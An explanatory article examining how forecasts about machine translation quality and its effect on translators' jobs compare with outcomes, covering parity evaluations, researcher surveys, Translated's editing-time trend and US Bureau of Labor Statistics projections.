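# How well forecasts of machine translation's effect on translators held up

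## How translators work and how machine translation changed

Machine translation (MT) is software that turns text or speech in one language into another without a human translator. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1940s, but most people first used it through a free website or phone app. Translators were competing with it years before chatbots made other office workers worry about the same thing. Since the early 2010s, government statisticians, economists, AI researchers and people in the translation business have forecast how good the software would get and by when, how many translators would still have jobs, how much work there would be and at what price, and which kinds of translation would be unaffected. Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts against what happened.

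Predictions that machines would replace translators go back to January 7, 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) recounts that people in the field were soon predicting fully automatic systems within a few years. Those hopes faded in 1966, when ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive. American research on it nearly stopped for more than a decade.

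### Who translates, and for whom

Translators work with written language, and interpreters work with speech or sign language, either while the speaker is talking or during pauses. Some people do both, but the skills and the working day differ. A translator usually sits at a desk, receives and returns files electronically, and writes in their native language. An interpreter has to be present when someone speaks, whether in a courtroom, on a hospital ward or on a video call. Software that translates documents therefore affects the two groups differently.

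US statistics count translators and interpreters together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, *Interpreters and Translators*, gives a combined total of about 73,900 jobs in 2025. About 30% of those jobs were in professional, scientific and technical services, which includes translation firms. Schools and colleges accounted for 15%, hospitals for 7%, and government, excluding schools and hospitals, for 5%. Many of the school and hospital jobs are presumably interpreting jobs, so a good part of the US total depends on demand for spoken and sign language interpreting.

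Another 28% were self-employed. The share is probably higher among people who only translate, though the figures do not separate them. Self-employment is common because clients need many languages, often in tiny amounts. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) gives this demand as the reason outsourcing has always been the industry's main business model. A manufacturer may need only a few pages of Estonian a year, which is too little work to employ a translator.

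Language companies sell translation or interpreting to clients, find people who can do it, manage the files and the checking, and pass much of the work to freelancers. The firms in the ELIS survey outsourced about 60% of their business, and only 3% of them did everything in-house. On average, 69% of their work came directly from end clients and the rest came from other language companies, so two or more firms can stand between the client who wants a text and the person who translates it.

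Freelancers depend heavily on these intermediaries. In the same survey, they did 42% of their work for direct clients and 58% for language companies. The share was similar in an older survey of more than 7,300 translators and interpreters, reported in *The Love-Hate Relationship That Freelancers Have with Agencies* (Pielmeier 2020). Respondents who worked with agencies got 72% of their income from them on average. The 17% who avoided agencies got none, so the average across all respondents was about 60%.

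The ELIS figures come from 654 freelancers and 179 companies, mostly European, and 88% of the companies had revenue below 5 million euros. ELIS Research warns that the data "are not objective and verifiable" and reflect the mood of the market as well as its facts. But official American wage data leave out the self-employed, so much of what we know about freelancers' pay comes from surveys like this one.

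Damage from MT would therefore look different for employees and freelancers. When an employer needs fewer translators, it lays people off, and the number of payroll jobs (jobs held by employees) falls. When a language company needs fewer freelancers, it contacts them less often. They are still translators, but they have less work or lower rates, and perhaps a second job.

### Pricing, translation memory and post-editing

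Translators charge a rate per unit of work, and the unit varies by country and task. English-speaking markets mostly price by the word. German-speaking markets often price by the line, conventionally 55 characters, and several Central European countries use a standard page, commonly 1,800 characters. Subtitlers may charge by the minute of video, while interpreters charge by the hour or day. A lower rate doesn't necessarily reduce yearly earnings, because a translator who accepts less per word can earn the same by translating more words, provided that there is enough work and each word takes less time.

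Translation memory changed translators' work before MT was good enough to matter to most of them. A translation memory is a database that stores each sentence a person has translated alongside its translation. When the same or a very similar sentence appears in a new document, the software shows the old translation for the translator to reuse or adapt. Unlike MT, it only retrieves what a human once wrote, so it has nothing to offer for a sentence unlike any in the database. According to Hutchins, vendors began selling it in the early 1990s as part of a "translator's workstation", and translators liked it because they stayed in control.

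At first translators also kept the time they saved. Compton (2019), in *Past is prologue all over again*, describes how by 1999 translation memory was changing from a tool for a few technically minded translators into one the industry expected everyone to use on every project. The savings moved from translators to language companies, and then to clients, through a table of discounts called a "fuzzy match grid". Translators got the full rate for new sentences, less for sentences that resembled a stored one (fuzzy matches), and least for exact repetitions. The grid produced a weighted word count, so a ten-word sentence with a close match might be invoiced as six words. Compton worked at a language company at the time and is writing from memory, without figures. Still, the account describes one way a tool that makes translators faster can lower their pay for a document without changing the nominal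 rate per word.

Post-editing applies the same reasoning to MT. The software produces a draft, and a human checks and corrects it instead of translating from scratch. Participants in the first MT conference, in June 1952, already assumed that people would have to edit the text before or after the machine translated it. Some hoped this would be temporary, but most expected it to be permanent. Buyers pay less for post-editing because they assume that correcting a draft takes less time than writing one. ITI (2026), the British professional body for translators and interpreters, objects that post-editing does not always save time, and that when it doesn't, the person doing the work bears the loss.

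### From statistics to language models

Most commercial systems of the early 2000s still ran on vocabularies and grammatical rules written by linguists. Statistical MT instead uses counts from a huge collection of human-translated sentences to work out which words and short phrases tend to correspond, then puts together the most probable combination for a new sentence. A group at IBM had revived this approach around 1989, using the French and English records of the Canadian parliament and no linguistic rules. To the surprise of most researchers, almost half the phrases either matched the human translation exactly or were legitimate alternatives to it.

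Google made the method free to everyone. Och (2006), in *Statistical machine translation live*, announced an online system for Arabic and English trained on billions of words. The training data combined text in the target language alone with human translations aligned with their originals, so the system learned partly from translators' work. Och said it did better on news than on novels and that users should probably not try it on poetry. Five years later, in Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), Och called translation "a computer science problem, not a linguistics problem".

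Google released its first Translate app for Android in January 2010, with features that included voice input and the translation of text messages (Google 2011). The app probably did more to widen access to MT, by putting it on phones, than to improve its quality, since the translations came from the same kind of system as the website's. The economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey use the app's release as the starting point for their study of translators' jobs in the United States.

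The main public translation services began using neural machine translation in 2016. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, tuned by training on translated sentences until the network can take in a whole sentence and produce a translation. Statistical systems had assembled their translations from pieces, and the results often sounded disjointed. With the full sentence as context, the new systems could choose words that fitted each other and put them in a natural order. Google's *Found in translation* announced the change for English paired with eight languages, among them French, German, Chinese and Turkish, and claimed that the company's own service was improving more in one leap than in the previous ten years combined. The change came first to heavily used languages. Together with English, the eight were the native languages of about a third of the world's population and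 made up more than 35% of Google Translate's queries.

Large language models (LLMs) came to public notice in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. An LLM learns to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and because that text is in many languages, it learns to translate, among other things. A user can also tell it who the readers are, which terms to keep or how formal to sound. LLMs differ less from earlier MT than they seem to. The newsletter Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* points out that ChatGPT uses the transformer, a network design that Google first used for MT in 2017.

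LLMs did not immediately solve machine translation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), which reports on the field's yearly comparison of systems, is subtitled "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". Two years later, the strongest general LLMs score well above a dedicated service such as Microsoft Translator in the tests that Tencent's translation team ran for *Hy-MT3* (2026). LLMs judged the translations, and one judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also among the systems tested, but the gap also appears in the scores from a judge that was not. Older services have meanwhile adopted LLMs, and Google Translate now uses the company's Gemini models. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion users translate around a trillion words a month across Google's translation tools. Not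 all of those words are work lost to translators, since the phrase people translate most often is "Thank you", which they would not have hired a professional to translate.

These dates matter for judging forecasters because a forecast may have come true through a technology the forecaster had never heard of. Forecasters writing in 2013 had only statistical systems to go by, and those writing in 2019 had seen neural MT but not ChatGPT.

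### What counts as a correct forecast

A forecast can be checked if it gives a quantity and a date and it is clear which data will settle it. Many statements about the future of translation don't meet this standard. In 2019, for instance, Compton predicted that the concept of the language barrier would "start to fade away" by 2029. This prediction has a date but no quantity, so fair-minded people could disagree in 2029 about whether it had come true. Compton also noticed, on rereading the technology predictions of 1999, that many were calls to action, describing futures that people wanted and then set about building.

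A forecast that gives a quantity and a date can be right or wrong separately about direction, size and timing. Suppose an economist writes in 2015 that MT will cut the number of translators in some country from 20,000 to 12,000 by 2025, and the count for 2025 comes in at 17,000. The economist got the direction right but the size badly wrong, forecasting a fall of 40% when the actual fall was 15%. The number might still reach 12,000 in 2031, which would make the forecast six years early, but in 2025 no one could have distinguished that from a plain overestimate. It also matters when the 3,000 jobs went, because if the number held at 20,000 until 2022 and dropped only after that, the software the economist had in mind in 2015 can hardly have been the cause.

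If this country published only a combined figure for translators and interpreters, as the United States does, and the number of interpreters rose from 10,000 in 2015 to 14,000 in 2025, the official total would rise from 30,000 to 31,000 even though the number of translators fell from 20,000 to 17,000. The economist would seem to have got even the direction wrong. A count of payroll jobs could mislead the opposite way, because it would no longer include a translator who left a staff job to freelance full time.

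Forecasters who give a range are less likely to be proved wrong. If the economist had said "between 11,000 and 18,000", the result would have fallen inside the range, but a range that wide is of little use to a young translator. The fair test of a forecaster is calibration, which is how closely their stated numbers and confidence match what happens. Judging it takes more than one forecast.

Some published numbers are also weaker claims about the future than readers tend to assume. A projection is an official estimate of future employment that depends on stated assumptions about the economy, so a recession can make it wrong even if its assumptions about MT were right. An exposure score rates how far AI could do or help with the tasks in an occupation. A high score for translators is compatible with fewer jobs, the same number of jobs with faster work, or more jobs if cheaper translation brings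 in enough new work, so a later count of jobs cannot by itself prove the score right or wrong.

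## Forecasts of when machines would match human translators

Forecasters have usually tried to predict the year in which software will translate as well as a human. Researchers call that point human parity, meaning that judges find machine output as good as a professional's under a stated test. A forecast should specify the test as well as the year, because the same system can reach parity on one test and fail another.

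### What it means to match a human

A dispute in 2018 showed that whether a machine appears to match human translators can depend on how the translations are tested. In March of that year, Microsoft researchers announced that their neural system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored translations one sentence at a time, and the system's scores did not differ significantly from a professional translator's.

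Samuel Läubli and colleagues then showed the same translations to professional translators. The translators had no significant preference for the human version's accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they read whole articles. Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a system that works sentence by sentence might call a minister "he" in one line and "she" in the next. Each line is a possible translation on its own, so only someone reading the whole article will notice the error.

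Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test came from articles originally written in English. For those sentences, the machine was translating translations, which tend to be simpler and more literal than ordinary Chinese prose. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did. Microsoft's result still held for the test it had used, but most readers of the announcement probably thought it applied more broadly.

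Another way to compare machine and human translation is to time the professionals who correct them. By that standard, MT reaches parity when its output takes no longer to check than a colleague's work. Ratings and timings can give different results, since a missing "not" in a contract might barely lower an average score but could take a translator several minutes to find.

### Kurzweil's 2029

In a June 2011 HuffPost interview, *Ray Kurzweil on Translation Technology*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human levels of translation quality by 2029. He didn't specify a test, languages or a type of text. He also thought human translation had limits, remarking that "even the best translators can't fully translate literature". He had earlier predicted that spoken-language translation would be common by 2019. In 2011, he judged that it wasn't quite common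 yet, although the software existed.

Kurzweil did not expect translators to lose their profession. "These technologies don't replace whole fields, in general," he told an interviewer. He compared translation to music, where unions had feared synthesizers in the 1980s but musicians ended up using them. He thought demand for language work would grow.

The forecast changed when others repeated it. Jaap van der Meer, founder of the translation-technology organization TAUS, cited the interview in his 2016 essay *The Future Does Not Need Translators*. According to the essay, Kurzweil predicted that MT would be "good enough to replace most human translators" by 2029. Kurzweil had predicted that level of quality but rejected the idea that MT would replace translators, so anyone who knew the forecast only from TAUS would have judged him on a claim he hadn't made.

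Van der Meer thought it conceivable that machines would overtake human translators in ten to twenty years, or between 2026 and 2036. He also asked others in the field for their views. Alex Waibel, a computer scientist who works on speech translation, expected superhuman performance within "a decade or two", depending on the use. Khalil Sima'an, a computational linguist in Amsterdam, forecast that in less than two decades machines would do most standard translation between the economically dominant languages. Marcello Federico, who led an MT research group in Italy, declined to give a date. He argued that no one could judge from success on French technical manuals how close the field was to good German–Turkish translation.

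### A forecasting website and the researcher surveys

Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit probability forecasts, asked in *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* (2017) when machines would reach a score "comparable to that of professional human translators". The criterion was a score of 45 on BLEU for English to French. BLEU, which IBM introduced in 2002, measures how many of the words and short phrases in a machine translation also appear in a human translation of the same text. Metaculus took 50 as the professional level and set the criterion about halfway between that and the best published score at the time, 40.56.

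The question opened on August 7, 2017 and drew 160 forecasters. Metaculus gives their median date as January 2021, with the middle half of the forecast running from August 2019 to August 2023. The answer was October 2, 2018, more than two years before the median and ten months before the start of that range. Well-calibrated forecasters should see a quarter of outcomes arrive before the start of their middle half, so this is limited evidence of bad forecasting. It does suggest that the crowd underestimated how fast BLEU scores would rise.

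The Metaculus question required only a credible paper reporting a score of 45 on comparable text, and Metaculus itself considered that score below professional level. The question's resolution therefore doesn't show that machines matched professional translators in October 2018. Even a score of 50 may not indicate professional quality, because a second professional translating the same text would choose different words and lose points for it. The translators in Läubli's study that year still preferred human translations of whole articles.

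AI researchers have also given dates. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. According to the paper's abstract, researchers expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages "by 2024". The survey question set a lower standard, a machine about as good as a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". However, the machine had to handle most types of text and most popular languages, including hard ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The 42 people who received this question gave a median estimate of eight years.

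Two harder translation tasks had later median forecasts. The median was 10 years, or 2026, for learning to translate speech in a new language from only subtitled films in that language. It was 16.6 years, or about 2033, for translating a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, with a single document in both languages to learn from.

A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), estimated an even chance of "human-level translation" by 2029. Only nine people answered, and their estimates ranged from one year to 200, so the survey is weak evidence that researchers had become more pessimistic as neural MT spread.

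Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions about the original 32 tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the expected dates moved one year earlier on average between those two rounds, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. In 2023, respondents expected six tasks to take more than a decade, and none of these was a translation task. They were estimating when a well-funded laboratory could build a system that could do each task within a year if it chose to, whether or not anyone would use it.

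The format of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents gave a year for a stated probability, and others gave a probability for a stated year. For machines beating humans at every task, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The median of eight years for translation is therefore less precise than it looks.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* counted the amateur-level forecast as fulfilled after only "a few quick tests of ChatGPT". A commenter disagreed but also had little evidence, having asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did.

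### Translated's time to edit

The most explicit calculation comes from Translated, a language company in Rome that also develops and sells MT, so predicting a date for near-perfect MT is good advertising for it. Its *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* uses time to edit, the average number of seconds per word that a professional spends checking and correcting a machine's suggestion. The company had records of 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. It set the target at one second per word, roughly the time a top translator needs to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes.

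TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reported in January 2023 that the average was about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds at the time of writing, and was expected to reach 1 second in around five years. If the 2-second figure is from 2022, the average fell by 1.5 seconds in seven years, or 0.21 seconds a year. At that pace, it would reach 1 second after another 4.7 years, in early 2027. Counting eight years, up to January 2023, gives 0.19 seconds a year and a date in the first half of 2028.

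MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* also gives 2027 or 2028, but puts the decline at "a little more than one-tenth of a second per year". That rate can't be right, because the article's own figures, around 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 about five years later, imply almost 0.2 seconds a year. At 0.11 seconds a year, the average wouldn't reach one second until about 2032.

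The arithmetic is correct, but the data are poorly suited to the one-second target. Translated removed every sentence that translators had left unchanged, reasoning that these carry no information about editing time. The trend therefore covers only sentences that needed correction, while the target describes a translation that needs none. Better MT should also produce more sentences that need no editing, which the average excludes. The average could level off above one second even as the share of perfect sentences kept growing.

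The trend also can't stay linear indefinitely. At the same slope, the time needed to check a word would reach zero in the early 2030s, but checking a word always takes some time. Translated explains the steady decline by saying that each further gain requires exponentially more computing power and data, and that developers have so far kept supplying them. If that is right, the forecast depends on the supply continuing to grow.

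The sample was favorable to machine translation in some ways, because it included only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese as target languages and left out sentences that took more than ten seconds a word to correct. But it also excluded large customers, whose specially adapted systems needed less correction. The software also changed during the period, from Google's statistical system to its neural one and then to Translated's ModernMT.

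Translated's MT still made about 50 errors per thousand words. About 10 remained after one top translator reviewed the text, and about 5 after a second review. In the TNW interview, chief executive Marco Trombetti limited the forecast to roughly the ten biggest languages and text of average complexity. He thought parity might never come for some rare languages and subjects. Along with the date for parity, Translated (2022) forecast a tenfold increase in demand for professional translation.

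The forecast isn't due yet, but someone could already check whether the trend is on course. If it has continued, the average should be between 1 and 1.3 seconds per word at the end of 2026. An average still close to 2 would mean that progress on this measure stalled soon after the company announced the trend.

### Machine quality in 2025 and 2026

The best public evidence on parity comes from WMT, the annual conference where researchers compare MT systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how people judged translations in 16 language pairs. The organizers addressed two of the objections from 2018 by using documents originally written in the source language and showing raters each passage in context. They also picked harder documents where they had enough to choose from. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in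 each passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100.

Fifteen of the pairs had professional translations, which reached the top group in only six. In the other nine, at least one machine ranked above them. The table gives the average scores for the 13 of these 15 pairs that used the 100-point scale.

| Languages | Professional translation | Best system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |
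| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | +5.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | +2.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | +2.3 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
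| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |

The other two language pairs were scored on a different scale. The professional translator ranked first in Japanese-to-Chinese translation and tied with two machines in English-to-Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose LLM, was the strongest system overall.

These results don't show that machines beat the best translators, because the professional versions came from several agencies and, Kocmi and colleagues caution, may not have been checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published novel. The choice of raters may also matter, as Toral had found in 2018. Working translators rated the Estonian, Icelandic, Korean and Japanese–Chinese translations, and the human version came first or tied for first every time. It came first in only one of the six pairs rated by a screened online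 crowd. However, the two groups rated different languages, and Microsoft's annotators, who were professional translators or linguists, ranked ten machines above the human version from English to Chinese.

For the organizers' closer look at Serbian, an MT researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents, noting unusually idiomatic passages as well as errors. The human translator did better than in the official ranking but still made clearly more errors than Gemini. About 4% of the words in the human translation were in unusually idiomatic passages, slightly more than in Gemini's.

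Fiction got the highest scores of any type of text, even though people often call literature the hardest thing to translate. This is weak evidence about literary translation, because the English source was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organizers hadn't selected it for difficulty. Raters looking for errors may also give high marks to prose that has none but has lost the author's voice.

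Machine translation quality varies among the less well-supported languages. Systems did very well in Bhojpuri, which is spoken in India and Nepal, but in Icelandic the best one scored ten points below the professional translator. In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, systems often produced Swahili instead, and Kocmi and colleagues call the output largely unusable. The machine and human translations into Maasai both scored below 10, which technically counts as human parity. The human score is so low that something must have gone wrong with the reference translation or the rating.

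The results for Egyptian Arabic show the danger of relying on automatic scores. Systems tended to translate into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian variety the task required. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for this language pair on automatic scores, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Tencent had used similar automatic scores to train it.

For 2026, the organizers broadened the test. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, announced new target languages, including Kazakh, Belarusian, Northern Sámi and Ladin, a small language of the Italian Alps. WMT (2026) planned to have people compare translations from nearly every system side by side, instead of letting automatic scores pick the finalists. The conference program, in Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), also lists a session of tests designed to expose weaknesses, on subjects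 such as legal terms in regional varieties of German and refusals to translate.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) automatically ranks the 2026 entries, placing OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and two systems built for the competition, Wayfinder and Lumen, consistently near the top and small open models near the bottom. FACET's judge is an LLM, which its developers acknowledge may penalize the freer choices people make when they translate from scratch.

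Evaluations are also moving away from new human translations as the standard of comparison. For its 2026 contest for automatic scoring methods, WMT specified that any reference translations would be machine output edited by people or selected by software. *REBEAL* (2026), subtitled "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice", tested how planted faults in the reference affected the ranking of nine systems. Most kinds of fault changed little, but swapping names reversed 8 of the 36 pairwise comparisons under two common scoring methods. Future claims of parity will need human raters and probably a newly commissioned human translation.

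On this evidence, the 2016 researchers' date of 2024 for amateur-level translation was right to within a year or two. Their forecast only required machines to match an untrained bilingual. By 2025, machines had passed professionals in two of the three hard languages the researchers named, Czech and Chinese, and were close behind them in the third, Egyptian Arabic. Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks too late for ordinary text in most major languages but may well prove too early for Icelandic. Trombetti sensibly limited his forecast to big languages and average text, but ratings cannot confirm it because it was about editing time.

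### Why a date for quality is not a date for job losses

Researchers expect the automation of all jobs much later than the automation of all tasks. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that every occupation could be fully automated by 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, which may come largely from the wording. Still, anyone who turns a forecast about tasks into one about occupations is adding an assumption that many of the forecasters don't seem to share.

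Translators could lose jobs before machines matched human quality, or long after. A hotel that wants the gist of its foreign reviews doesn't need professional quality, so it could have stopped paying for translation as soon as a free service produced readable text. Van der Meer expected something like this in 2016, when he forecast "Fully Automated Useful Translation" instead of the high-quality automatic translation that researchers had promised in the 1950s.

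A drug company translating a patient leaflet into Estonian, by contrast, could go on paying a translator for years after parity, perhaps for fewer hours. Even if the machine makes no more errors than a professional on average, the company can't find its errors unless someone there reads Estonian, and it may want a named person to answer for the text. Neither the hotel's translator nor the drug company's could have learned from an accurate forecast of the parity date when the work would stop.

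## Official projections of the number of jobs, and the count that followed

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections of the number of jobs in hundreds of occupations, including interpreters and translators, and people use them as career advice. Splinter's *Why translation is the fastest-growing career in the country* quoted BLS's forecast of 46% growth between 2012 and 2022, compared with 11% for all careers. NYU's *U.S. Department of Labor Statistics Show Promising Growth for Translation Interpreting* (2017) cited a later projection of 29% growth between 2014 and 2024 to prospective students as evidence of "a bright future for the industry". BLS now expects 2% growth over ten years.

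### How BLS makes a projection

BLS's *Employment Projections*, part of the agency's handbook of methods, sets out six steps. BLS starts with the Census Bureau's population projections and multiplies the figure for each demographic group by the share it expects to be working or looking for work. It enters the resulting labor force into a commercial model of the economy, along with assumptions about productivity, inflation, energy prices and government policy, to project gross domestic product. BLS then divides that total into the goods and services people will buy, calculates how much each industry must produce to supply them, and estimates how many workers each industry will need.

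BLS first considers occupations in the sixth step, when it divides each industry's jobs among them. BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 18,150 interpreter and translator jobs in the industry group that contains translation firms, or 2.12% of the group's employment. If the group grew by 10% in a decade and that share stayed the same, it would employ about 20,000 interpreters and translators. If BLS also expected software to cut the share by a tenth, the projection would be 18,150 × 1.10 × 0.90, or about 18,000, slightly fewer than at the start. BLS does this for every industry and adds up the results.

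BLS economists use their judgment to estimate how the share will change, after reading articles and news stories, interviewing experts and studying past data. They consider whether an industry will produce something different, outsource work it used to do itself, get more output from each worker, or give a task to another occupation or to a machine. MT could affect translators in several of these ways at once, and the economists have to combine these effects into one number.

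BLS also assumes full employment in the final year, because it wants to describe lasting changes and leave out the business cycle. A recession in that year will tend to make its projections look too high.

BLS gets its data on payroll jobs from surveys of employers, and its data on the self-employed, including freelancers, from a household survey with a smaller sample. It warns that its projections for the self-employed tend to be more volatile, and that the total for an occupation is generally more certain than the split between the two groups.

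### Eleven editions

BLS replaces its profile of the occupation with each new projection, so the table combines figures from BLS's own pages with figures that others reported at the time, especially Slator, a news site for the language industry. For four editions (2012–22, 2020–30, 2021–31 and 2022–32), the final number is approximate because it comes from applying a rounded growth rate to the starting number.

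| Edition | Jobs in first year | Projected jobs in final year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–20 | 58,400 | 83,000 | 42% |
| 2012–22 | 63,600 | 92,900 | 46% |
| 2014–24 | 61,000 | 78,500 | 29% |
| 2016–26 | 68,200 | 80,300 | 18% |
| 2019–29 | 77,400 | 92,900 | 20% |
| 2020–30 | 81,400 | 100,900 | 24% |
| 2021–31 | 69,400 | 83,300 | 20% |
| 2022–32 | 68,700 | 71,400 | 4% |
| 2023–33 | 78,300 | 80,100 | 2% |
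| 2024–34 | 75,300 | 76,600 | 2% |
| 2025–35 | 73,900 | 75,400 | 2% |

The early optimism had some basis. BLS counted only 22,000 jobs in 2000, according to *A Look at Data on Changes in our Profession* (2021) in the NAJIT Observer, from the American association of court interpreters and translators. By 2020 the count was 81,400. It then fell by 12,000 in one year, but BLS still projected growth of 20%. BLS changed its outlook only with the 2022–32 edition.

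A change of definition can't explain these swings. BLS has revised its list of occupations twice since 2004, but interpreters and translators have kept the same code and almost the same description.

### The projections for 2020, 2022 and 2024

BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that no independent projections exist for most occupations, so the agency compares its own with what it calls a naive model. This model, the constant-share benchmark, assumes that each occupation will keep its present share of all employment. It is easy to calculate, and BLS accepts that its own more elaborate method should do better most of the time.

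The benchmark assumes that translators and interpreters keep a constant share of total employment, so it depends on how fast total employment grows. A forecaster at the time would have had to use BLS's projection for the whole economy, but the actual growth is now known. In 2012, for example, BLS expected total employment to grow by 10.8% by 2022, which gives a benchmark of 63,600 × 1.108, or about 70,500 translators and interpreters. Total employment actually grew by 13.2%, according to BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012–22, which raises the benchmark to 72,000. The table gives both versions, except for 2010–20, which BLS did not evaluate because the pandemic had affected the data for 2020.

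| | 2010–20 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in first year | 58,400 | 63,600 | 61,000 |
| BLS projection | 83,000 | 92,900 | 78,500 |
| Constant share, projected total employment | 66,800 | 70,500 | 65,000 |
| Constant share, actual total employment | – | 72,000 | 68,900 |
| Count in final year | 81,400 | 68,700 | 75,300 |

BLS's projection for 2020 was 1,600 jobs above the count of 81,400, which comes from *Why become an interpreter?*, a page promoting the career. A benchmark that assumed the occupation would grow at the rate BLS projected for all jobs was 14,600 too low. BLS's *Employment by occupation* gives that rate as 14.3%, from 143.1 million jobs to 163.5 million.

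BLS projected that the occupation would gain 29,300 jobs by 2022. It gained 5,100, so the projected number of jobs was 35% above the count. A forecast that held the occupation's share of total employment constant would have been 3% too high, or 5% if it had used the actual total for 2022.

BLS's accuracy seems to have improved again with the 2014–24 edition, which projected 3,200 jobs, or 4%, too many. The benchmark was 10,300 jobs too low when based on projected total employment and 6,400 too low when based on actual total employment.

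However, BLS scores its projections by each occupation's share of employment, so that errors in projecting total employment don't affect the comparison. By that measure, the 2014–24 projection for translators was less accurate than the benchmark, which assumed no change in share. BLS expected the occupation to grow by 28.7% and total employment by 6.5%, which would have raised the occupation's share by 20.8% (1.287 ÷ 1.065 = 1.208). According to BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24, total employment actually grew by 12.9%. The occupation grew by 23.4%, so its share rose by only 9.3% (1.234 ÷ 1.129 = 1.093). The projection was therefore off by 11.5 percentage points, and the benchmark by 9.3.

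The projected count was nearly right because two errors partly cancelled. BLS underestimated the total number of jobs in the economy and overestimated the share held by translators and interpreters. With the right total and the same share, it would have projected about 83,200 jobs, 7,900 too many. The benchmark's projection of the share was only slightly more accurate than BLS's, though, and would have been less accurate if the actual count had been just 1,000 higher.

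Across all detailed occupations, BLS does somewhat better than the benchmark. It was closer for 475 occupations in the 2014–24 evaluation, and the benchmark was closer for 345. For 2012–22, the figures were 432 and 316. For the broad group that includes translators, artists, designers, athletes and journalists, the benchmark was closer in both evaluations. In an older evaluation, for 2008–18, BLS was right 52% of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy, about the rate expected by chance.

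A single final year is also a weak test. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) explains that the size of an error may depend on events peculiar to that year, above all a recession. For translators, the choice of year can matter even without a recession. The 2014–24 projection of 78,500 jobs for 2024 was almost exactly the number BLS counted in 2023, 78,300, but nearly 10,000 more than it counted in 2022.

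### The self-employed and the verdict for 2024

BLS counts both payroll jobs and self-employment as employment, and the sudden recovery after 2022 came entirely from self-employment. The next table splits each total using the percentage of self-employed workers that BLS published with it. Because those percentages are rounded, figures in the last two columns could be off by about 400 jobs.

| Year | Total | Self-employed, % | Self-employed | Payroll jobs |
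|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 58,400 | 23% | 13,400 | 45,000 |
| 2016 | 68,200 | 22% | 15,000 | 53,200 |
| 2019 | 77,400 | 21% | 16,300 | 61,100 |
| 2021 | 69,400 | 20% | 13,900 | 55,500 |
| 2022 | 68,700 | 21% | 14,400 | 54,300 |
| 2023 | 78,300 | 32% | 25,100 | 53,200 |
| 2024 | 75,300 | 27% | 20,300 | 55,000 |
| 2025 | 73,900 | 28% | 20,700 | 53,200 |

The total number of jobs rose by 9,600 between 2022 and 2023. The estimate of self-employed workers rose by 10,600, or 74%, while payroll jobs fell by about 1,000. The BLS survey of employers also shows no recovery in payroll jobs, with 52,170 in May 2021 and 51,560 in May 2023, when the standard error was about 1,400. Slator reported that 52,160 of the 68,700 jobs in 2022 were "currently filled", but this was almost certainly the payroll count, and most of the supposed vacancies were freelancers.

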